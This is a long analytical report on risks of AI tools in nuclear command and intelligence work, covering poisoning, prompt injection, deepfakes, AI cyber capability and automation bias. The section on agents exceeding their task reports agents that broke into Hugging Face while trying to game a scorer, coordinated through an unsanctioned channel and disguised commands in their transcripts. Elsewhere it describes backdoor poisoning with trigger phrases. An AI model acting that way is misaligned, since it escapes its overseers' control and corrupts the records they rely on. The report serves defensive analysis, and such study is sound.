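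Whether staff use general-purpose AI tools for nuclear work is harder to find out than whether the Pentagon is buying a new warning system. A dedicated system needs a contract, a budget and usually a public request to companies. A general-purpose tool may need only an account that an employee already has for other work. Even a complete list of account holders on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, would not show who had asked it about Russian launchers.

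Governments would probably keep any use of chatbots by nuclear staff secret, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that it isn't happening. Strategic Command could give a clearer answer without revealing any plans, by stating which kinds of nuclear staff work may involve generative AI and whether it checks that staff keep to those limits. Saying nothing leaves rivals to guess which tools the staff use, and Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising.

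## Whether an adversary could corrupt what AI tools report

An adversary who wanted to mislead a president through an AI tool would have to tamper with the tool, its training data or the material it processes. Researchers had studied similar attacks on nuclear systems before government offices began using language models. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a Chatham House paper (Unal and Lewis, 2018), describes three. Data manipulation alters the information that missile systems and their operators receive. Spoofing creates false information that seems to come from a legitimate source. Jamming stops information from getting through.

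Unal and Lewis list 13 parts of the nuclear enterprise that attackers might exploit. Most are technical, such as the links between command centres, but the list also includes the analytical centres that gather and interpret intelligence. They also warn that dual phenomenology can fail if an attacker interferes with the communications that carry the sensor readings. The United States was already deceiving sensors in the early 1960s, when it spoofed Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to test the equipment and its operators.

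AI enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an adversary could try to enter, alter or disrupt a system. With conventional software, an attacker usually has to change the program or the data it processes. A machine-learning model's behaviour also depends on its training examples, and a single sentence in a document can change what a language model writes about that document.

### Altered inputs

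A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, for instance by labelling vehicles in satellite images as launchers or lorries. Small changes to an image can make it choose the wrong label, because the patterns it relies on may differ from the features a person would look for. An adversary can cause such errors without access to the computer if it controls what the sensor observes, and every state controls the appearance of its own launchers.

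The analyst would see an ordinary label, perhaps with a high confidence score. The attack is best suited to intelligence and situation monitoring, where hiding a real launcher or inventing a false one could change assessments of a slow-moving crisis. Dual phenomenology would make it much harder to fake a missile attack this way.

Developers can train and test a classifier on deliberately altered images, and analysts can look at the image themselves or compare it with data from another kind of sensor. An attacker usually doesn't know which model the other side uses, and a pattern that fools a classifier in a laboratory may fail from a different angle or in different weather.

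### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means planting material in the data a model learns from or consults. An attacker might publish web pages that a developer later collects, or work for a contractor that writes training examples. Researchers had often assumed an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute.

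Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

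The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had over 20 times more clean training text than the smallest. An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the poisoned share of the largest model's data was

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

A second experiment tested the attack during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model to a task. The researchers taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so users would have had no reason to distrust it.

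These results make poisoning look more practical, but they are far from showing that someone could corrupt an intelligence tool. Gibberish is easy to notice, so a useful attack would have to produce something subtler, such as a summary that omits a caveat about one country's missiles. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether the hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, survives realistic safety training of the kind companies give a model before release. Continued training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors.

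The study doesn't cover classified systems. If an agency adapts a commercial model trained on the public web, isolating the agency's network doesn't remove any backdoor already planted in the model. The attacker would still have to get the trigger into the model's input at the right moment. Defenders can filter training data and search finished models for backdoors, though searching is difficult when they don't know the trigger.

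A simpler attack is to poison the documents that a tool consults. If an analyst's search tool draws on an open collection of news and reports, an adversary can add a false report and hope that the tool retrieves it. This is ordinary disinformation, except that the tool may combine the false report with reliable ones in a single fluent answer. An agency can reduce the risk by controlling what enters the collection and showing the analyst where each claim came from.

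### Instructions hidden in a document

A language model receives both the user's request and the document it is asked to summarise as text, and it can't always distinguish instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in material that the model will read. The attacker only has to get a document into the material an analyst gives the model, and doesn't need access to the model or the network.

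The analyst would see a summary that looked normal, as in the hypothetical warhead briefing. Intelligence reporting is the most exposed step, because agencies deliberately collect text that adversaries wrote. The danger is greater if the tool is an AI agent that can also search databases or send messages, since a hidden instruction might then change what it does as well as what it writes.

Developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, which makes this kind of attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Restricting what the tool can do is more dependable, because a model that can only summarise one report can't alter the database or contact anyone. After an attack, the hidden text would remain in the file for investigators to find, which might deter an adversary that wanted to avoid blame.

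### Suppliers, stolen information and outages

A supplier can spread a corrupted product to customers who trust it. Unal and Lewis note that software companies often keep a way into their own products to fix faults, and attackers may find it. They also describe computer chips that corrupt or leak data while appearing to work. Attackers regularly target military contractors, and they breached General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010.

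An attacker who compromised one model update could affect every tool built on that model, from intelligence summaries to strike planning. Staff would see only slightly different answers, which legitimate updates also produce. An agency can keep a fixed version of the model, test each update before accepting it, and use models from different suppliers for work that needs independent checks. But routine tests would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger.

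Stealing information from a model breaches confidentiality. A model trained on secret reports may reproduce parts of them, and the questions planners ask it may reveal which options they are considering. An attacker would need to query the model, read its stored conversations or copy its files, and users probably wouldn't notice. Theft can also support an integrity attack, because an adversary with a copy of the model could privately test deceptive images or documents until one worked. Agencies can keep the most sensitive material out of training, limit each user's tool to documents that user is cleared to read, and watch for unusual queries.

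A denial-of-service attack makes a tool unavailable, for example by overloading it or cutting its connection. Users notice at once, so the harm depends on whether they can still do the work by hand. An intelligence office that relies on a model to read its reports may have too few people to read them in a crisis. Regular exercises with the model switched off would show whether the office could manage without it.

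### Deepfakes and impersonation

An adversary could use a deepfake to deceive a leader without touching a government's AI tools. A deepfake is a video, image or recording that someone has altered or generated to look or sound real, and it can reach a leader through television or a phone. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Dumbacher argues that a deepfake could persuade a leader that an attack had begun. For example, a president who had just seen a convincing fake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of a war.

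Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two ways a fake could affect a nuclear decision. Officials may come across it while verifying a warning, since they may check foreign leaders' statements, social media and news reports as well as satellite data. A president may also see it directly. She says that President Trump sometimes reposts deepfakes, and she worries that leaders may trust what they see for themselves or on their devices over an intelligence assessment.

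She cites a 2022 deepfake in which Ukraine's President Zelensky appeared to tell his people to put down their weapons, and a 2023 fake of President Putin announcing full mobilisation. People believed the second, but neither example shows a government changing its nuclear posture because of a fake. A more serious case came in October 2022, when Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. According to a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that this campaign used deepfakes and other disinformation and risked a war between NATO and Russia. Western governments publicly rejected the claim, so the case also shows officials resisting a nuclear deception.

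Impersonation is more targeted than a public video. In 2025 someone used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to get information from his counterparts, according to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*. The attempt had no reported link to nuclear weapons, but someone could use the same method to pose as an ally and give a president's adviser a false warning.

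A president has to prove his identity with codes before ordering a launch, but someone who phones an adviser with bad news faces no such test unless the adviser calls back on a known number. Agreed procedures like these may protect officials better than software that tries to recognise fakes. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to detect, but looks to institutions more than to digital tools for protection. Dumbacher similarly wants participants in critical national security calls to consider only verified and unaltered data. She also suggests requiring time for intelligence professionals to validate the information behind a decision, which would suit a decision to strike first better than a response to a missile warning.

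### Why NC3 is hard to corrupt

The main sceptical argument is that attacks that look simple in principle are extremely difficult to carry out against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated".

His argument rests on what such an operation would require. The attacker would need long reconnaissance and detailed technical knowledge of the other state's systems. It would have to test and rehearse the attack, because commanders would want to know it would work. It would also have to predict how the target's staff would react when something went wrong, since they might switch to another system. During the operation, it would need feedback from inside the network and a way to send new instructions, and each message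 could expose it.

Nuclear states can isolate critical networks from the internet so that an attacker can't connect from abroad. They can vet the people who work on the systems and the companies that supply parts. They can also build in redundancy, which Lindsay considers a recurring principle of defence. Parallel sensors, communications links and authentication methods help staff find and overcome corrupted data. Systems built in different ways are harder to defeat with one attack, although they are harder to connect with each other.

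The consequences of being discovered would discourage many attackers. Lindsay thinks a state that broke into a rival's NC3 would want other forces to protect it if the operation failed, so the most likely attackers are other nuclear powers. He considers all his scenarios for escalation from cyberattacks very unlikely, but thinks they deserve attention because a nuclear war would do so much harm.

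A sceptic could extend the argument to AI tools. An adversary that corrupted a summary could rarely know whether an editor would delete the altered text, whether anyone important would read it, or whether another report would contradict it. It might spend years gaining access and still have no effect on a decision.

### Stuxnet and the information that feeds NC3

Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the best-known counterexample to the claim that isolation keeps attackers out. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant, whose control systems were isolated from the internet. The code is generally thought to have reached those systems on removable drives or contractors' equipment. It also replayed normal readings to the operators while the machines were failing, which made it an integrity attack.

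Stuxnet shows that a capable state can reach an isolated system and deceive the people monitoring it. But Lindsay points out that the attack took many years of preparation and extensive intelligence resources, and he expects the NC3 of a working nuclear force to be a harder target. Unal and Lewis write that an attacker might reach a submarine's systems when it docks for maintenance, even though people may regard the submarine as secure because it is cut off from outside networks while submerged.

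An adversary may be able to corrupt AI tools outside NC3 without malware like Stuxnet. Isolating a network blocks outside connections, but an intelligence agency still has to bring in foreign speeches, intercepted messages and satellite images to interpret. If one of those documents contains a hidden instruction, a summarising model will read it whether or not its network is isolated.

Lindsay's own framework allows for this. He describes national intelligence reporting and political assessment as "not strictly part of the NC3 enterprise", though leaders depend on both in a crisis. He also warns that propaganda and agitation on social media could be destabilising if they confuse those assessments. An adversary that plants a misleading document avoids many of the obstacles he describes, because most of them apply to taking covert control of NC3.

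Corrupting the information that feeds nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is easier to attempt than breaching NC3 itself, but much harder to aim. An attacker who had breached a command network might choose which message to change and observe the result, whereas one who plants a document has to hope that an analyst gives it to an AI tool, that the tool responds as intended and that nobody checks. There are strong reasons to doubt that an attacker could forge a launch order, but much weaker reasons to doubt that one could cause an occasional false summary.

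### How AI changes the attacker's abilities

Lindsay wrote in 2019, when an operation against a hardened network needed a large team of skilled people. Tests by AISI suggest that AI is making some of that skill much easier to obtain. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends.

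The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The first two results below come from its report on the pace of progress, and the third comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

| Range | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network without active defences; the attack takes 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
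| Cooling Tower | Small network without active defences | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted route for an attacker | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models devised and tested new techniques without human help.

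The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting attacks. The network had automated protection but no people or AI responding to alarms, one important security feature was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result also doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, which one would expect a nuclear command network to have.

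The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the models' performance. It adds that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it doesn't say how much AI contributed.

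Even a perfect score on Zero Energy wouldn't settle whether an attacker could corrupt a briefing. The models had to gain control of part of a network, but the attacker would also have to find the right document, change it plausibly and stay hidden until someone used it. That requires the knowledge of people and routines that Lindsay considers essential. AI might help an attacker acquire this knowledge by sorting through stolen documents, but these tests didn't measure that.

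More states may soon have such capabilities, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in the institute's tests, and AISI later found a smaller gap. That comparison doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the latest advances as quickly.

The same abilities help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. Over two weeks, AISI used several leading models to search a copy of its research platform for configuration errors, and its staff found and fixed several real problems. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes similar trials in public-sector networks, but cautions that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily do well at real defensive work.

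Defenders of nuclear systems may find it harder to use this advantage. Haigh advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, update or monitor them properly. A commercial company can often do that. The American command system must always be able to carry out an order, so its operators can't simply switch off an old component, and they have to test each repair before trusting it. An intelligence agency can update its office tools more easily than these operators can update the command system.

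### Agents that exceed their task

AI tools can also produce false or unauthorised results without outside interference. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack.

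Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as assigned. The attack grew out of their search for ways to trick the automated scorer. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

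The investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts, but they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they say those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says that, apart from the removals it notes, nothing important to the conclusions was taken out.

On 28 July, in a similar incident, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and later introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

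Both incidents happened in hacking tests, where the agents had tools and permissions that a summarising model wouldn't need. They don't show how often an agent doing intelligence work would exceed its instructions. But intelligence staff can also unknowingly assign an agent an impossible task, such as finding a second source for a claim that has only one. If the agent treated a repeated version of the first report as independent, it would create the same kind of false confirmation that misled the adviser in the hypothetical briefing.

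The Hugging Face attack also weakens two safeguards an agency might plan to use. An agency could give the same question to several agents and compare their answers, but the comparison is worth little if the agents can communicate. It could also review their activity logs, but METR found that agents had developed a way to make one command appear as another in their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. In the British case, staff discovered the problem by monitoring data leaving the network. An agency that gives agents intelligence work would need a similar record that the agents can't change.

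## Whether people would catch a false or corrupted assessment

When governments promise to keep a human in the loop, they are counting on that person to notice if an AI tool gives a false assessment, whether through its own error or an adversary's interference. The usual evidence that people can do this comes from the Cold War, when warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening. Those alarms could have led to mistaken retaliation if a human had not detected the error, according to an essay in War on the Rocks.

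### Four false alarms

People did catch these errors, but in most cases they could consult evidence that the fault had not affected, rather than relying on good sense alone.

| Date | What the system showed | What contradicted it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A new American radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty | The radar station worked out that its signals had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway | Before NORAD had informed the president |
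| 9 November 1979 | Displays at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet attack, which came from a training scenario | Satellites and radars had detected no missiles | Less than six minutes |
| 3 June 1980, and again on 6 June | Displays at Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from submarines, first 2 and then 220 | The warning sensors had detected nothing, and displays at different command posts disagreed | Within minutes, though engineers took days to find the faulty chip |
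| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported five American Minuteman missiles | Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles | Within minutes, with the missiles supposedly 20 minutes away |

Officers could dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 without unusual insight because they could contact the sensor sites, which had detected nothing. In 1980, the fault was in equipment that carried messages from NORAD to the other command posts. The equipment constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers changed without any pattern and looked wrong to the people watching.

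An AI tool might remove that kind of clue. A language model can easily turn inconsistent reports into one readable account, and someone who sees only that account won't know that the reports were inconsistent. A well-designed tool would point out the inconsistencies, but in 1980 people could notice them even if the designers of the message system hadn't planned for it.

Petrov's case is different because he had no second sensor to contradict the satellites when he decided. He reasoned from what he knew about nuclear strategy. According to one account, he then did not report the warning, but according to others he telephoned his superiors and told them the system had malfunctioned.

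### The value of departing from procedure

In a 2026 article in *Survival*, Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, uses the 1960 and 1983 alarms to argue that human "user error" can protect the world. In 1983, procedure required Petrov to report the launch, but he broke the rule because the warning made no sense to him. Orlando thinks that if Petrov had reported it, his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a nuclear response, because tension was extreme at the time.

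Orlando reads the deterrence theorists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling as saying that deterrence works only if leaders have time, can communicate and can reassess what is happening. People hesitate, feel fear and doubt what they are told, and he thinks these supposed imperfections give a crisis a chance to de-escalate. An AI system has no such feelings, and he argues that it also copes badly with unfamiliar situations and has trouble recognising its own mistakes. He would let AI analyse data, support intelligence work and make equipment more reliable, but never decide on a launch.

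Orlando concludes that handing the launch decision to an automated system would bring no gain in security and a risk of catastrophe. Hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a decision to as little as three minutes, and some experts want an automated system that would guarantee retaliation even if an attack destroyed the command network. Orlando accepts that an attacker who suspected such a system might be less willing to strike.

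The false alarms are limited evidence of human judgement, because no nuclear attack has ever taken place against a country with a missile-warning system. Every alarm was therefore false, and everyone who dismissed one was right. An officer who ignored every warning without looking at it would have the same perfect record as Petrov. The history shows that people have been willing to doubt a machine, but not how well they tell a false warning from a real one. Orlando's belief that the Soviet leadership would have launched is also a judgement about a decision that nobody had to make. Soviet ground radars could have checked the satellites' report before any missiles arrived.

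His argument also has little bearing on AI that only informs people. Petrov doubted the alarm because he believed the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive strike. Suppose he had spent the previous week reading, in assessments drafted with a faulty AI tool, that Washington was planning a small surprise attack on Soviet command bunkers. An alarm showing five missiles would then have seemed to confirm those assessments. He would have been just as free to depart from procedure, but would have had much less reason to.

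### What a second alarm is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the evidence is independent. The numbers are illustrative, not drawn from any real warning system. Suppose that at a given moment, before any alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. Each of two sensors detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. In a million such moments, there would be an attack in 100 and none in the other 999,900.

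| Alarm | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 × 0.99 = 99 | 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 | 99 ÷ 10,098 ≈ 1% |
| Both sensors, with independent errors | 100 × 0.99² ≈ 98 | 999,900 × 0.01² ≈ 100 | 98 ÷ 198 ≈ 50% |
| Both sensors, when half of each one's false alarms come from a shared AI layer | 100 × 0.99² ≈ 98 | 999,900 × (0.005 + 0.005²) ≈ 5,024 | 98 ÷ 5,122 ≈ 2% |

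A single alarm is weak evidence of an attack because attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. A second, independent alarm is much stronger evidence because two unrelated errors seldom happen together. In the last row, both sensors send their data through the same AI software, which makes both give a false alarm in 0.5% of moments. Each sensor also has its own unrelated faults in another 0.5% of moments, but these very rarely happen at the same time (0.005 × 0.005). Almost all double false alarms therefore come from the shared software, and the second alarm adds hardly any evidence to the first.

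This is a common-cause failure, and the person in the loop can become part of it. Suppose an officer sees both alarms, reads the AI software's explanation of them and agrees that they look real. If her agreement depends only on that explanation, the chance of an attack is still about 2%. Now suppose she phones a third site, which has the same error rates as the other two sensors but whose data never passes through the software. If that site has detected nothing, about 1 real attack remains for every 5,000 false alarms (98 × 0.01 against 5,024 × 0.99). A rule requiring human approval would treat the two checks as the same, although only the phone call gives her new evidence about whether the attack is real.

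The result also depends on the starting estimate of the chance of an attack, which comes from intelligence. If corrupted reports had convinced the leadership that this chance was already 1 in 100, the same two alarms through the shared software would imply about a 66% chance of an attack instead of 2%. People in an emergency conference don't do this calculation, but they do take an ambiguous warning more seriously when they already expect an attack. An adversary or a faulty tool could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous without affecting any sensors.

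The example may be too favorable to the shared software, since it assumes that the software never hides a real attack. It also assumes that someone knows what share of false alarms have a common cause. In practice, engineers may discover a shared fault only when it happens.

### Automation bias in experiments

Even when independent evidence is available, people have to look for it, and automation bias can lead them to favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines this problem through accidents with Tesla's driving software, incidents with Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and failures in American air defence. An essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House argues that people handing over too much of their thinking to military AI is a greater danger than the technology itself.

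Air defence is the closest comparison to missile warning, because its operators also have little time to decide whether an object on a screen is hostile. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot missile system killed three people. The automated tracking and identification systems failed. Operators were in the loop, but their units routinely left the automated settings on, and they had become used to letting the system proceed.

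*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on this kind of decision, in which about 9,000 adults had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Roughly 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: five with nuclear weapons (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and four without (Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden). In Russia and China, the survey covered only people in cities.

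After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm
- whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
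- whether the advice was correct

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. People with the least background switched an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

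The effects are real but fairly small, and the experiment measured how often people changed their minds, not how often they made mistakes. Some switches were wise. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, and it is sensible for people who do little better than chance to take advice from a well-tested adviser. People who did badly in practice also switched more often, as one would hope. Among participants with low confidence in their own ability, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

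Human advice had much the same influence. Calling the adviser well tested raised the rate of switching by 1.7 percentage points for AI and 1.6 for a human analyst. Harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points with AI advice and 4.1 with human advice. When participants thought the adviser was well tested, they followed the human a little more often than the algorithm. These results suggest that part of what looks like excessive trust in machines is a general willingness to take advice under pressure. AI is still a concern because one model can advise every analyst in a building at once.

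The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for identifying aircraft, which is a job for fairly junior personnel. It matters more for intelligence analysis, because an analyst with years of experience of Russian missile forces knows far more about her subject than someone who has just learned to recognise a silhouette. But participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the analyst in the warhead case reads the AI summary first and may never form her own opinion. An agency could ask analysts to record a judgement from the original report before opening the summary, as in the experiment, but it would lose most of the time the summary saves.

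In the *Texas National Security Review*, Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias will become less likely as people learn more about AI. His experiment with Kahn only partly supports this, since reliance on AI rose with experience before it fell. A military that gives chatbots to thousands of beginners might therefore see reliance rise first. But the experiment compared different people at one point in time, so it doesn't prove that any individual would follow the same path while learning.

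Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) applied these worries to nuclear forces before language models were in general use. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* warned that operators might surrender their judgement to an automated warning system in a crisis, especially if they couldn't see how it worked. It also argued that good automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. The paper expected cautious government bureaucracies to be slow to adopt machine learning for high-risk tasks, but that expectation is less reassuring now that chatbots are widely used in government.

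A more relevant test would give intelligence analysts a stack of reports and a language model to summarize them, with an important caveat left out of one summary. It would measure how many analysts noticed the omission, with and without a deadline. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable also wanted to test people and software together. They described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. This makes users harder to train, because they can infer little about the next summary from a model's good performance on forty routine ones.

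### When the tool is persuasive

An analyst who doubts a summary may ask the model to justify it. The answer could help if it sends her to the original passage, but it could also talk her out of a correct suspicion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared conversational AI with skilled people who had strong incentives to persuade. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

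Deciding whether to give to charity is very different from deciding whether an adversary has loaded its warheads. Analysts have training, colleagues and other documents to consult, and most would not treat a chatbot's argument as evidence. But the result weakens the common reassurance that a person can always question the machine. Questioning works as a check when the answer contains something the person can verify. If the answer is only more argument, the better debater may win even when wrong, and Hackenburg and colleagues give good reason to think that the AI will often be the better debater.

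The same skill could help a model that had correctly detected a missing caveat persuade a stubborn adviser to take it seriously. It would be equally useful to an adversary who had corrupted the model, and the adviser would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

### The school in Minab

The most serious recent test of human review took place in a conventional war. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A Pentagon investigation began in March. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

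The role of old data is well established. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating it from the base were finished by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The main American targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times had earlier found that targeting staff relied on satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school.

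In 2019, an intelligence analyst recorded changes to the site in a system with no connection to the main database, and staff missed the note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the site then went through a review that looks thorough on paper and traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. The military now runs much of this process through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven helped them do much of that work in several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24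 hours.

There were many reviewers, but they all started from the same wrong entry. Albergotti makes the related point that reviewers who did not compare old and new pictures had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A lawyer who checks whether it is legal to attack a naval headquarters can do her job perfectly and still approve an attack on a school if the file lists the school as a naval headquarters. The calculation with the shared AI layer applies here too, with an old database in place of the software and several layers of staff in place of the sensors.

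A specialist team might have checked other sources. The Pentagon had units that worked to reduce harm to civilians, partly by mapping who lived and worked around a target. Before the war, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut several of these teams by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. Officials said such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and they did not know whether one would have caught the mistake.

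The dispute is mainly about AI's role in the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failings in wartime. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused it. The newspaper reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets.

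By September, officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times described a larger role for AI. They said some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. It isn't clear why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

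These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have worked as its makers intended and still have contributed, if people checked less because they thought the software was checking. A writer for the legal site Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that "human error" may be inseparable from the AI systems, since those systems shape how people process intelligence. That seems right in general, but it doesn't establish how much Maven mattered in this case. Staff in the same hurry might have approved the same target from a paper list.

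Agahi presents Minab as showing what happens when people rely on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. People clearly failed to verify it, but the false statement in the published accounts was an old database entry, and nobody has shown that an AI model invented or altered it. Minab is therefore better evidence that people fail to catch errors passing through an AI system than that AI systems produce them.

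Several other articles, including Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, give the same explanation, but they repeat a Bloomberg investigation and don't confirm it independently. The Pentagon's own report could settle more, but in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said officials intended to delay it until after the elections at the earliest. Later that month David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision to strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, and that would not contradict the accounts of what went wrong. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a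 military target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The Decoder describes one way AI might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts hope software could automatically compare a proposed target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already found some anomalies. Such a tool would provide the independent evidence that the reviewers lacked, but only if it consulted other sources rather than just rereading the same database. It would also give staff a better reason to assume that the software had already checked the target.

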